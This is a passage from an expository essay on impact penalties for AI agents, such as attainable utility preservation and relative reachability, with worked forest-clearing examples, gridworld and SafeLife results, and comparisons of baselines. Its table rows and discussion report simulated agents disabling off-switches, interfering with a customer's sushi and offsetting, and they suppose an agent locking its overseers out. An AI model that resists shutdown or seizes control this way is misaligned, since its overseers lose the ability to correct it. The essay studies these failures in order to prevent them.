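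Lukas Gloor, whom the essay also quotes, accepts much of the objection but still thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important. Even careful future people would have some harm left to prevent, he argues, and they might discover considerations that change which outcomes seem worst. He denies only that a small credence in optimistic moral views is enough to make it the top priority. One commenter on the essay pointed out that its title is too broad, since the argument concerns extinction and not every attempt to preserve options. Another thought option value works best when the same person will hold the options later, though even that person might become selfish or corrupt.

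An agency that distrusts its successors can restrict the choices it leaves them. It could attach a covenant to the land that allows clearing only after an independent report, accurate 80% of the time, identifies the biomass interpretation as correct. If the courts enforce the covenant, leaving the forest to the indebted successor is worth 4.68 instead of 1.8.

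## Attainable utility preservation and how it performed in tests

A covenant protects a particular forest from a danger that somebody foresaw. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to build agents that keep their options open wherever they work, without anyone listing the things they must not destroy. One way is to penalize an agent whenever it changes what it could do later.

These researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent picks an action, and the current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent also has a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a discount factor γ. The *Q-value* Q(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. One of the actions is a *no-op*, written ∅, which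 means doing nothing for a step.

In the forest example, keeping the forest for a year is the no-op. If the reward function is the biomass interpretation and γ is 0.9, clearing now has a Q-value of 10. The no-op has a Q-value of 9, because the agent can still clear the forest next year.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent its task reward minus β × *d*. Here *d* measures how far the agent has moved the world from a *baseline*, such as the state that would have come about if it had done nothing, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions, which would stop the agent from making an omelette because that means breaking eggs. With a penalty, the agent will break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it will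 walk round a vase if breaking it would save only a few steps.

The simplest choice for *d* is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. This measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible step, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead counts the states that the agent has lost. Write reach(*s*, *x*) for how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*, from 0 (never) to 1. If the agent is in state *s* and the baseline is *s*′, then

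*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(reach(*s*′, *x*) − reach(*s*, *x*), 0), summed over all *N* states *x*.

Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a small simulated world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can no longer move it. A slightly longer route pushes the box to one side, where the agent can still move it. Neither push is fully reversible, because even if the agent pushes the box back, the agent ends up on the other side of it. The simple measure therefore gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shortest route. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer one.

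For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a measure of the designers' true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. The test therefore shows that a suitable β exists, but not how designers could find one when they can't write down their true preferences.

Relative reachability also depends on how finely the agent's model divides the world into states. Suppose the forest agent's model has only three states, which are old forest, bare land and plantation. Clearing the forest puts one of the three out of reach, so *d* is 1/3. If the model distinguishes ten plantations by their row spacing, clearing puts one state in twelve out of reach and *d* falls to 1/12, although the loss is the same. Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting options had the same weakness. Weighting the states could correct for this, as Krakovna proposed in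 reply to Armstrong. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

### From states to goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with goals. In *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the designer supplies the reward function R for the task and a set of *auxiliary goals*, which are further reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. The agent doesn't pursue the auxiliary goals, but it pays for changing how well it could pursue them. With Q*ᵢ* as the Q-value for goal R*ᵢ*, the penalty for an action is

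PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary goals.

The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. The size of this sum is arbitrary, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the goals the same but makes the penalty ten times as large. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by the total that the agent could achieve after doing nothing for a step:

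SCALE(*s*) = Σ Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

The full reward is then

R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner and colleagues interpret it loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong R might be.

Suppose the forest agent's designers chose the biomass interpretation as its reward, so clearing earns 10, and the auxiliary goals happen to be the two interpretations. Adding 30 to every value in the species column avoids negative numbers without changing the goal.

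| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of clearing now | Q-value of doing nothing this year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Species | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | | 39 | 31 |

The scaled penalty is 31/39, or about 0.79, so clearing the forest is worth 10 − 0.79λ. The agent keeps the forest if λ is above about 12.6. The agent doesn't need to know how probable each interpretation is to make this calculation, but the designer has to choose λ. A value of λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the task's reward. If clearing earned 1 instead of 10, the threshold would be about 1.26.

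### Why arbitrary goals might be enough

The list in this calculation included the species interpretation. Turner and colleagues hoped the method would also work when the right goal is missing from the list. They conjectured that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even if nobody knows what that is.

The reason is that different goals depend on the same things. In a factory, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine can't make any of its products. Suppose again that the instruction was really about the nearby town's water supply. Auxiliary goals such as gathering mushrooms or giving walkers shade might still lead the agent to keep the trees, because clearing them would ruin those goals too.

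This is a conjecture about how goals are related in the real world, and Turner and colleagues supported it with experiments. What they proved is that the learning process converges, meaning that its estimates settle down. The process is a form of *Q-learning*, in which the agent improves its estimates of Q-values by trial and error:

1. The agent takes an action *a* in state *s* and observes the next state *s*′.
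2. For each auxiliary goal it works out a new estimate of what the action was worth, R*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) + γ max Q*ᵢ*(*s*′, *a*′), which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action *a*′.
3. It moves its old estimate of Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) towards the new one by a fraction α, called the learning rate.
4. It uses its current estimates to calculate the penalty and the scale, and from them R_AUP.
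5. It updates its estimate of the Q-value for R_AUP in the same way, and goes back to the first step.

In the experiments, the agent acted at random for 4,000 episodes. For another 2,000, it mostly chose the action with the highest estimated Q-value for R_AUP and otherwise explored at random. This trial and error is harmless in a simulation that resets after each episode, but a real forest can't be reset. Shaik and Venkataraman found that agents learning without resets kept getting permanently trapped as their surroundings became less reversible, while agents with resets continued to learn.

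### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small grids of squares on which an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 if it caused a particular side effect, but it was not told about the penalty. An agent that did both therefore scored −1, less than one that did nothing.

By default, AUP used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. The model-free version of AUP learned only from experience, and its scores were averages over 50 trials. The full version planned nine steps ahead, using a perfect model of the world and the Q-values that the model-free version had learned.

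| World | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Model-free AUP | Full AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
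| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Nobody had told the agent that crates or people mattered, and as few as five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence for their conjecture. They reasoned that if goals were unrelated, an agent would need an enormous number of random ones before one resembled "avoid side effects".

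The evidence is good for worlds of this size, but they have only dozens of states, and a goal that gives every state a random value will often give a high value to some state that an irreversible push makes unreachable. It is much less clear whether a few arbitrary goals would cover most of what matters in a real forest.

The model-free version failed the off-switch test because it compared each action with doing nothing for only one step. In that test, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch at once has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250, using the experiment's γ of 0.996. Doing nothing for one step has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling is therefore only 1. The full version compares disabling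 the switch with doing nothing for several steps, which ends in shutdown, so its penalty is much larger.

Relative reachability failed two tests because of its baseline and because it counted only losses. Either method could make those choices differently, so the failures are weak evidence about whether goals work better than states. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it made the same choices as AUP. AUP has a clearer advantage in computation, because it needs a set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal, whereas relative reachability compares every state with every other.

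The experiments also show that the usable range for λ can be narrow. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero and made the scaled penalty exactly 1. Completing the task was therefore worth 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67, and an agent with λ above 1 never completed it. When λ was too small, the agent pushed the crate into the corner.

Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. This works if a useful action has a smaller penalty than the harmful one, as in the gridworlds. The forest agent has no such action. If its designers lowered λ gradually from 100, it would do nothing until λ reached 12.6, and then it would clear the forest.

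### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves through the grid and earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile patterns of green cells, which the agent's reward function ignores. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

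Learning Q-values for 30 random goals would have taken far too much experience in a world this large, so the agent had only one auxiliary goal. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to obtain this reward, and the last 3.9 million learning the real task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The gradual increase let the agent learn the task before the penalty became strong enough to make doing nothing attractive. The formula also changed slightly, averaging over the auxiliary goals and omitting the scaling term.

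The results below compare AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

An agent penalized for every difference from the starting state did better at protecting green cells in the second and third tasks, where little changed by itself, though it earned less reward. In the fourth task it wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP had an advantage because it only lightly penalized changes that were easy to reverse, such as moving crates in SafeLife, which the agent could put back later.

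The paper proves that if an agent can certainly get from one state to another and back, in at most *k* steps each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attainable value of any goal differs between the two states by at most (1 − γ*ᵏ*)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With SafeLife's γ of 0.97 and a *k* of 3, that is about 2.9 out of a possible 33. A small difference doesn't guarantee that the agent can get back, since an irreversible action carries no penalty if it doesn't affect any of the auxiliary goals.

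Surprisingly, one goal was enough, though it was less arbitrary than it sounds because the network had learned it from what the agent saw. Turner and colleagues also tried a goal that was a random weighted sum of the points in a reduced image. This goal cut side effects by 48% in the fourth task but only slightly in the others. Using four or eight learned goals made the results worse, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain this, but badly learned Q-values may be part of the reason.

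The size of the benefit also varied between runs. In a second set of runs on the first task, with the same default settings, AUP caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalized agent, compared with 28% in the first set. In the main comparison, the agents were tested on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. With a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and with higher values it stopped moving.

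### Later versions of the penalty

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of AUP in a design for agents that let people correct them or switch them off. The agent has five goals in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding changes to what is attainable, and finally doing its task. For the fourth goal, Nayebi adapts the penalty to an agent that can't observe the whole state of the world. Each of *k* auxiliary functions *uᵢ* scores states from 0 to 1, for example by whether the off-switch works. The penalty is the average change in the expected scores:

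(1/*k*) Σ |E_before[*uᵢ*] − E_after[*uᵢ*]|,

where the two expected values use the agent's beliefs before and after it acts. The order of priority removes much of the difficulty of choosing λ. Any penalty above a minimum size outweighs everything the task could offer, so if clearing the forest crossed that line, no amount of timber could make up for it.

Nayebi proved that in a formal game about an off-switch, the best policy for this agent is always to wait for approval. If the agent learns its goals with small errors, the risk that it breaks one of the safety rules stays proportionally small. These results are theorems rather than tests, and engineers still have to measure the five quantities accurately. According to Nayebi, current measures of impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but agents that work for hours with tools will need richer data.

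*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces Q-values with scores from several overseers. It raises λ after harm and lowers it after safe actions, to keep the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. This suits an agent that makes many similar decisions. It would do little to protect a country's last old forest, because the first harm would be the loss of that forest.

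Penalties can still produce an agent that does nothing. In an experiment in *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty but no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run. The paper recommends using the reward to get the agent to do the task and the penalty only to influence how it does it.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a different objection, that AUP protects the agent's own options rather than those of the people it affects. If a forestry agency fences off a forest and keeps the key, its penalty is small because it can still do almost everything it could do before, but the villagers who gathered firewood there have lost their access. The paper instead proposes limiting harm to others first and letting the agent pursue its own goal within that limit.

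### Written rules about irreversible actions

Developers of language models also give their models written guidance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and plays a large part in Claude's training. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm in the world", even if asked to. If Claude thinks it should depart from what its users want, it should choose the most cautious action available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. It should preferably raise concerns before it starts, because leaving a job half-finished can do more harm than finishing it or never starting.

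The constitution also warns against too much caution. It says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and its list of faults includes refusing reasonable requests over unlikely harms and asking too many questions during simple tasks. It has no parameter like λ for weighing these faults against the risk of irreversible harm. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to firm rules, which it reserves for cases such as those where mistakes would do severe harm.

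OpenAI (2025) directly addresses misunderstood goals in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. One example is an assistant that deletes all the files when told to clean up a desktop. Under the Spec, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. It should also limit side effects, in case it understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

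Unlike a written instruction, a computed penalty is part of what the agent maximises. It applies to every action, including ones that nobody foresaw, and the agent doesn't need to understand what irreversibility means. But the penalty protects only what affects the auxiliary goals, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

The effect of an instruction depends on how the model understands words such as "harm" and on how well training has made the model follow instructions. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. The advantage of an instruction is that the model can use everything it knows about people to follow it. An AUP agent would probably avoid all of Armstrong's buckets, while a language model that knew what was in them could kick over the bucket of tap water and spare the one holding the dead husband's bath water.

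Some systems for agents that use software tools combine the two approaches. Kang and colleagues compute their reversibility scores from a person's notes and compare this with asking a language model whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi use their five classes in a program that requests approval for the riskier actions. In recorded runs that contained attacks, the program stopped the relevant action for approval in all 29 cases they could trace, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguished reading from writing. It added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs.

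Both approaches still depend on the agent's ontology. If a forest agent uses the coarse model, in which land awaiting replanting is still forest, it computes a penalty of zero for clearing. A written instruction never to cause irreversible harm wouldn't stop it from clearing the forest either.

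## Choosing the goals whose attainability is preserved

An AUP penalty protects only what its auxiliary goals depend on. Turner and colleagues mostly generated these goals at random. The forest agent already has a list of goals that might be the right one, so its designers could use those instead, namely the biomass and species interpretations. This proposal combines existing ideas, and some published methods come close to it.

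### Weighting the interpretations

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general formula that covers both AUP and relative reachability:

*d* = Σ *wₓ* · *f*(*Vₓ*(*s*′) − *Vₓ*(*s*)), summed over the sources of value *x*.

As in relative reachability, *s* is the agent's state and *s*′ is the baseline, here the state after a year of doing nothing. *Vₓ* is the value of a state according to source *x*, *wₓ* is the weight of that source, and *f* determines how a difference in value counts. AUP weights all sources equally and takes the absolute value of each difference.

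As in the earlier AUP calculation, replanting now raises the attainable biomass value from 9 to 10 and lowers the attainable species value by 30.

| What counts | Simple sum | Weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1 + 30 = 31 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8 |
| Losses only | 30 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |
| Losses minus gains | 30 − 1 = 29 | 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 |

The designers can make up for the fall from 31 to 6.8 with a larger λ, so only the relative sizes of the penalties for different actions matter. Suppose the agent could sign a permanent covenant never to clear the forest, with a penalty of 9 under the biomass interpretation and none under the species interpretation. In a simple sum, the covenant's penalty is 9, far below the 31 for clearing, but weighted by credence it is 7.2, slightly more than the 6.8 for clearing.

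Credences also stop the penalty from depending on how finely the designers divide the list. If they split the biomass interpretation into ten versions that all behave alike, the average change from clearing falls from 15.5 to about 3.6, and the old forest loses most of its protection. With credences, each version gets a weight of 0.08 and the penalty stays at 6.8.

The drawback of weighting by credence is that the penalty exists in case the agent has misunderstood its goal, and its credences may be part of the misunderstanding. If the agent wrongly gives the species interpretation a credence of 0.01, the weighted penalty for clearing falls to about 1.3, while the simple sum is still 31. Equal weights protect the right interpretation as long as it is on the list, even if the agent thinks it very unlikely.

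### If the agent will learn its goal later

The 5.2 in the table is the option value calculated earlier, since waiting for full information is worth 7.2 and clearing now is worth 2. Signing the covenant is worth 0, which is 7.2 less than waiting, and its penalty is also 7.2. So if the agent is certain to learn the right interpretation next year, the weighted losses minus the weighted gains equal the value it gives up by not waiting.

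Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, proved a more general result. In their model, a person knows the true reward function, and the agent has only a probability distribution over the possible ones until the person reveals the truth. One of their examples is an Uber driver without a customer, who should wait somewhere within easy reach of many likely ones. If the agent has the same chance *p* of learning the truth at every step, its best policy until then is to maximise

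expected reward − *p*/(1 − *p*) × (average attainable value at the baseline − average attainable value now),

using a lower discount factor, (1 − *p*)γ. The averages weight each possible reward function by its probability. The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) takes the place of λ, so the strength of the penalty depends on how soon the agent expects to learn its goal. If *p* is one half, the factor is 1, and if *p* is a tenth, it is 1/9. An agent that will probably never learn the truth should simply maximise expected reward.

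This is the closest published work to a penalty based on interpretations, since the agent's credences could serve as the distribution. However, Turner and colleagues didn't derive AUP itself from the model, and they concede that the distribution is hard to specify.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for remaining able to complete tasks it might receive later, weighting each task by its probability. Their experiments treat all possible goal states as equally likely, but they suggest learning the probabilities from human feedback.

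### Gains and losses

*Conservative Agency* penalizes an agent for becoming better able to achieve goals, as well as less able, because people have to be able to correct the agent. An agent that is switched off can achieve nothing, so disabling the off-switch makes it better able to achieve almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage the agent from doing this, and a version of AUP that counted only losses failed the off-switch test.

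Krakovna and colleagues found the same in their experiments on relative reachability, when the baseline was what would have happened without the agent. The agent disabled the switch when it was penalized only for losses, but not when it was penalized for all changes. This difference didn't appear in another test, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

In the forest example, suppose the ministry is about to take the forest back, after which the agent could achieve nothing with it. By changing the locks, the agent could keep control and raise its attainable biomass value from 0 to 9. Compare this with buying better seedlings, which would raise the attainable biomass value from 9 to 20 and leave the old forest alone. Weighted by credence, the penalties are:

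| Action | All changes | Losses only | Losses minus gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and replant | 6.8 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Lock out the ministry | 7.2 | 0 | −7.2 |
| Buy better seedlings | 8.8 | 0 | −8.8 |

None of the penalties in these columns is satisfactory. Only a penalty on all changes discourages the agent from locking out the ministry, but it also penalizes buying seedlings more than destroying the forest. A penalty on losses alone permits both the lockout and the purchase. If gains offset losses, the penalty for each becomes negative, so the agent is rewarded for locking out the ministry. Turner and colleagues (2022) call the choice between such versions "more of an art than a science".

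Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalizing gains can hinder desirable change. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and discovers how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. The system should remove it, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

In the same plant, the size of an effect is a poor guide to its harm. If the penalty depends on the total mass of waste, the system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a lower one still allows the toxic reaction. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the penalty has to reflect which effects are good or bad, and that nobody knows yet how to specify this.

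### Random goals and candidate interpretations

Choosing auxiliary goals at random requires no knowledge of the right goal. Turner and colleagues tested this approach by giving an AUP agent 20 random auxiliary goals in two of the earlier gridworlds. They scored it on how well it would do if it learned the true goal after ten steps. Across 1,000 randomly generated true goals, it beat an unpenalized agent 78% of the time in the world with the crate. In the world with the person, it won only 49% of the time, and the median difference was close to zero.

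The AUP agent scored 472 and 495 points higher on the designers' actual goal in the two worlds. On the exact opposite of that goal it was only 2 and 20 points behind, so it had kept open both what the designers wanted and the reverse. But testing on random true goals favoured random auxiliary goals, because the researchers generated both in the same way. People's goals don't come from a uniform distribution over states of the world.

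Armstrong (2019) raised this problem in *Reversible changes*, using the example of a bucket of water. Randomly chosen goals may or may not include some that depend on the salt in the water, so the agent may protect a worthless bucket or kick a valuable one. *Simplified preferences needed* similarly asks why an impact measure should preserve vases and not the convection currents in the room. An agent working in a forest with random goals might be penalized for disturbing fallen leaves but not for wiping out a rare beetle.

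The agent's own interpretations are more relevant, and neither depends on fallen leaves. But they leave out anything the list's author overlooked. If the instruction to protect the forest was really meant to protect the nearby town's water, the agent could divert the town's stream with almost no penalty, as long as the trees and animals survived.

Interpretations can also stop working when the agent's ontology changes. Suppose an auxiliary goal refers to a category that the new model doesn't contain, and the software responds by giving every state the same default value. All the differences for that goal are then zero, so its part of the penalty disappears without warning. A translation like de Blanc's would preserve that part of the penalty, but might give the goal the wrong meaning. The agent should therefore rebuild its list of auxiliary goals after every change of ontology, and avoid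 irreversible steps until it has finished.

Turner and colleagues suggest a middle course, using goals that are somewhat relevant to the task. A factory robot might first learn to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. When its designers give it a more ambitious task, they can keep the earlier goals as auxiliary ones, so that the robot is penalized for breaking vases or making a mess. A forest agent could use jobs that foresters have done elsewhere, such as preventing floods or managing pasture. Its designers could give these jobs a tenth of the total weight, to stand in for interpretations that nobody has thought of.

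### Whose abilities count

Turner's original post about the method, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, first defined bad impact as a "decrease in our ability to achieve our goals", then dropped the word "bad". But the formula measures only what the agent can achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* objects that an agent can therefore keep its own options while people lose theirs.

Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Some of the agent's possible future tasks involved the sushi, so an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible took it off the belt before the customer could eat it. The agent left the sushi alone when the researchers stopped rewarding it for preserving tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

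A more direct solution is to measure what other people or agents can achieve. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add an extra reward when the agent finishes in state *s*:

γ × α₂ × Σ P(*V*) · *V*(*s*), summed over possible value functions *V*.

Each *V* describes how well others could do from that state, and P(*V*) is its probability. The "caring coefficient" α₂ determines how much others' prospects count compared with the agent's own reward. The same formula could be applied to a person's possible interpretations of a goal, with a credence for each.

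In one experiment, two agents had to share a single key to a factory. When α₂ was zero, the first agent took the key away, and the second failed at its task. When α₂ was above about 0.011, the first agent returned the key, which lowered its own reward by 1 and raised the second agent's by 90. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent let the second go first, which shifted 8 points of reward from the first to the second without increasing the total.

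Caring more about one party can hurt another. In a second example, the agent can reach an exit quickly by walking through somebody's garden. It walks through if it gives the owner's interests no weight and goes round if it gives them a little. If it gives them a great deal, it accepts a penalty of 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version that penalizes harm to others but gives no credit for helping them. In a task with a doll that others would want later, this agent left the doll where it was, because moving it closer to most of them would have taken it further from one.

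In the forest example, measuring the ministry's abilities and counting only losses gives a better result than any column in the table. Clearing still has a penalty of 6, because it takes away the ministry's chance to save the species. Buying seedlings has no penalty. Locking out the ministry has a penalty of 7.2, because the ministry could otherwise have achieved 9 under the biomass interpretation. Gains don't have to count here, since the agent's increase in power shows up as the ministry's loss. If they did count, the agent would incur a penalty whenever it helped anyone.

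This version requires the agent to have a model of what the ministry can do, and its designers have to decide whether villagers and loggers count as well. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions. They also acknowledge that different parties' rewards may be on very different scales, and that an agent might put off finishing its task to avoid being held responsible for what follows.

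### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Every choice of goals or parties uses some information about what people value. Armstrong argued that this is unavoidable, because only human preferences can determine when a robot may kick a bucket. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna agreed with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values.

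Another form of the objection is that no measure of impact can be at once objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful. A designer could penalize every departure from doing nothing by more than the reward for any task. This measure is objective, and it is safe if doing nothing is safe, but the agent never acts. To let the agent do something, the designer has to permit some effects and forbid others, and whether an effect is a catastrophe depends on what people care about. If people had cared above all about being better than machines at Go, a program that beat the world champion would have been a catastrophe.

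One reply is that real catastrophes damage the ability to pursue almost any goal, so an objective measure can detect them. A program that wins at Go, by contrast, leaves people able to switch it off and do nearly everything they did before. This is a good answer for losses that people can recover from, but it is weaker for goals that a single event can make permanently impossible, such as preserving a rare beetle, because the beetle's extinction would hardly affect most other goals.

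Armstrong and Krakovna agreed on the other reply, which is to give up some objectivity and use limited information about human preferences. A penalty based on interpretations does this because its designers need to know the instruction's possible meanings but not which one is right.

If neither of the designers' interpretations of the instruction is right, the agent will pursue the wrong goal and the penalty will protect the wrong things. Giving some weight to random goals, or to other foresters' jobs, reduces this risk because those goals don't depend on how anyone read the instruction.

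## The baseline against which lost options are measured

An impact penalty compares what an agent can achieve after acting with what it could have achieved otherwise, so the designers have to decide what "otherwise" means. In the forest calculations, this baseline was a year of doing nothing. This caused no trouble because the forest stayed the same while the agent waited. If the world is changing by itself, or the agent's earlier actions are still having effects, the choice of baseline can completely change what the agent does.

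Researchers have mostly used three baselines:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began work.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had done everything it did except its latest action, and had done nothing instead.

Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline reflects a different assumption about why the world suits people's goals. Designers who use the starting state assume that things were well arranged when the agent arrived. Those who use the inaction baseline assume that events already under way would have arranged things well. The stepwise baseline fits a world in which people and natural processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

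### Interference and offsetting

The starting-state baseline penalizes an agent for changes it didn't cause, even the movement of a clock's hands, so the agent has a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in an earlier version of their sushi restaurant, where the agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touched the sushi. Under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent took the sushi off the belt with the starting-state baseline and left it alone with the other two baselines.

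This behaviour is called *interference*. In their later work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues define it by imagining that the agent gets no reward for its task. The agent should then follow its default course, such as standing still. If it could get more auxiliary reward by doing something else, it has an incentive to interfere.

Their smallest example has two states. The world will change irreversibly from the first to the second unless the agent prevents it. The agent earns a reward for remaining able to do future tasks, and no baseline filters those tasks. It will prevent the change unless tasks that need the second state are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks that need the first, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, they must be at least ten times as likely. An agent with no idea what people will want next therefore tries to stop the world from changing.

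The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates a new problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another test, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. To avoid this penalty, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, a behavior called *offsetting*.

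With the inaction baseline, the agent moved the vase to safety and then put it back in every version that counted gains as well as losses. It also did this in some versions that counted only losses, because once the vase is safe, the agent needs a few more steps to reach a state in which it is broken. With the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to put the vase back, because the next comparison starts from a world in which the vase is already safe.

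Turner and colleagues compared the three baselines in their five gridworlds, using versions of AUP that planned ahead and counted all changes.

| Baseline | Options (crate) | Damage (person) | Correction (off-switch) | Offset (vase) | Interference (pallet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

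The starting-state agent disabled its off-switch because it was running at the start. Being switched off would have been a large change, while disabling the switch kept its abilities much as they were.

This result is less certain than the other two failures in the table. When Krakovna and colleagues ran the same test with their own implementation, none of the agents with a starting-state baseline disabled the switch, probably because disabling it was irreversible.

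### Harm that arrives later

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, so the penalty is small. When the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the breakage adds no penalty.

*Inaction rollouts* are meant to catch such effects. The agent uses a model of the world to predict two futures. In one it takes the action and then does nothing more, and in the other it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the agent pays for the breakage at the moment it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all later times. For each source of value *x*, they calculate

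RV*ₓ*(*s*) = (1 − γ) Σ γ*ᵏ* · *Vₓ*(*s₍ₖ₎*), summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on,

where *s₍ₖ₎* is the state after *k* steps of doing nothing from *s*. The penalty depends on the difference between this average after the action and the same average after doing nothing.

Rollouts make an agent pay for setting harm in motion, but they give it no reason to prevent that harm afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that has to go to a shop:

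1. The agent is at home with the door shut and a vase standing inside. To leave, it has to open the door. The rollout predicts that wind will come through the open door and knock over the vase, so the agent pays for a broken vase when it opens the door.
2. The agent is now outside, and the vase is still intact. If it does nothing, the door stays open and the vase breaks.
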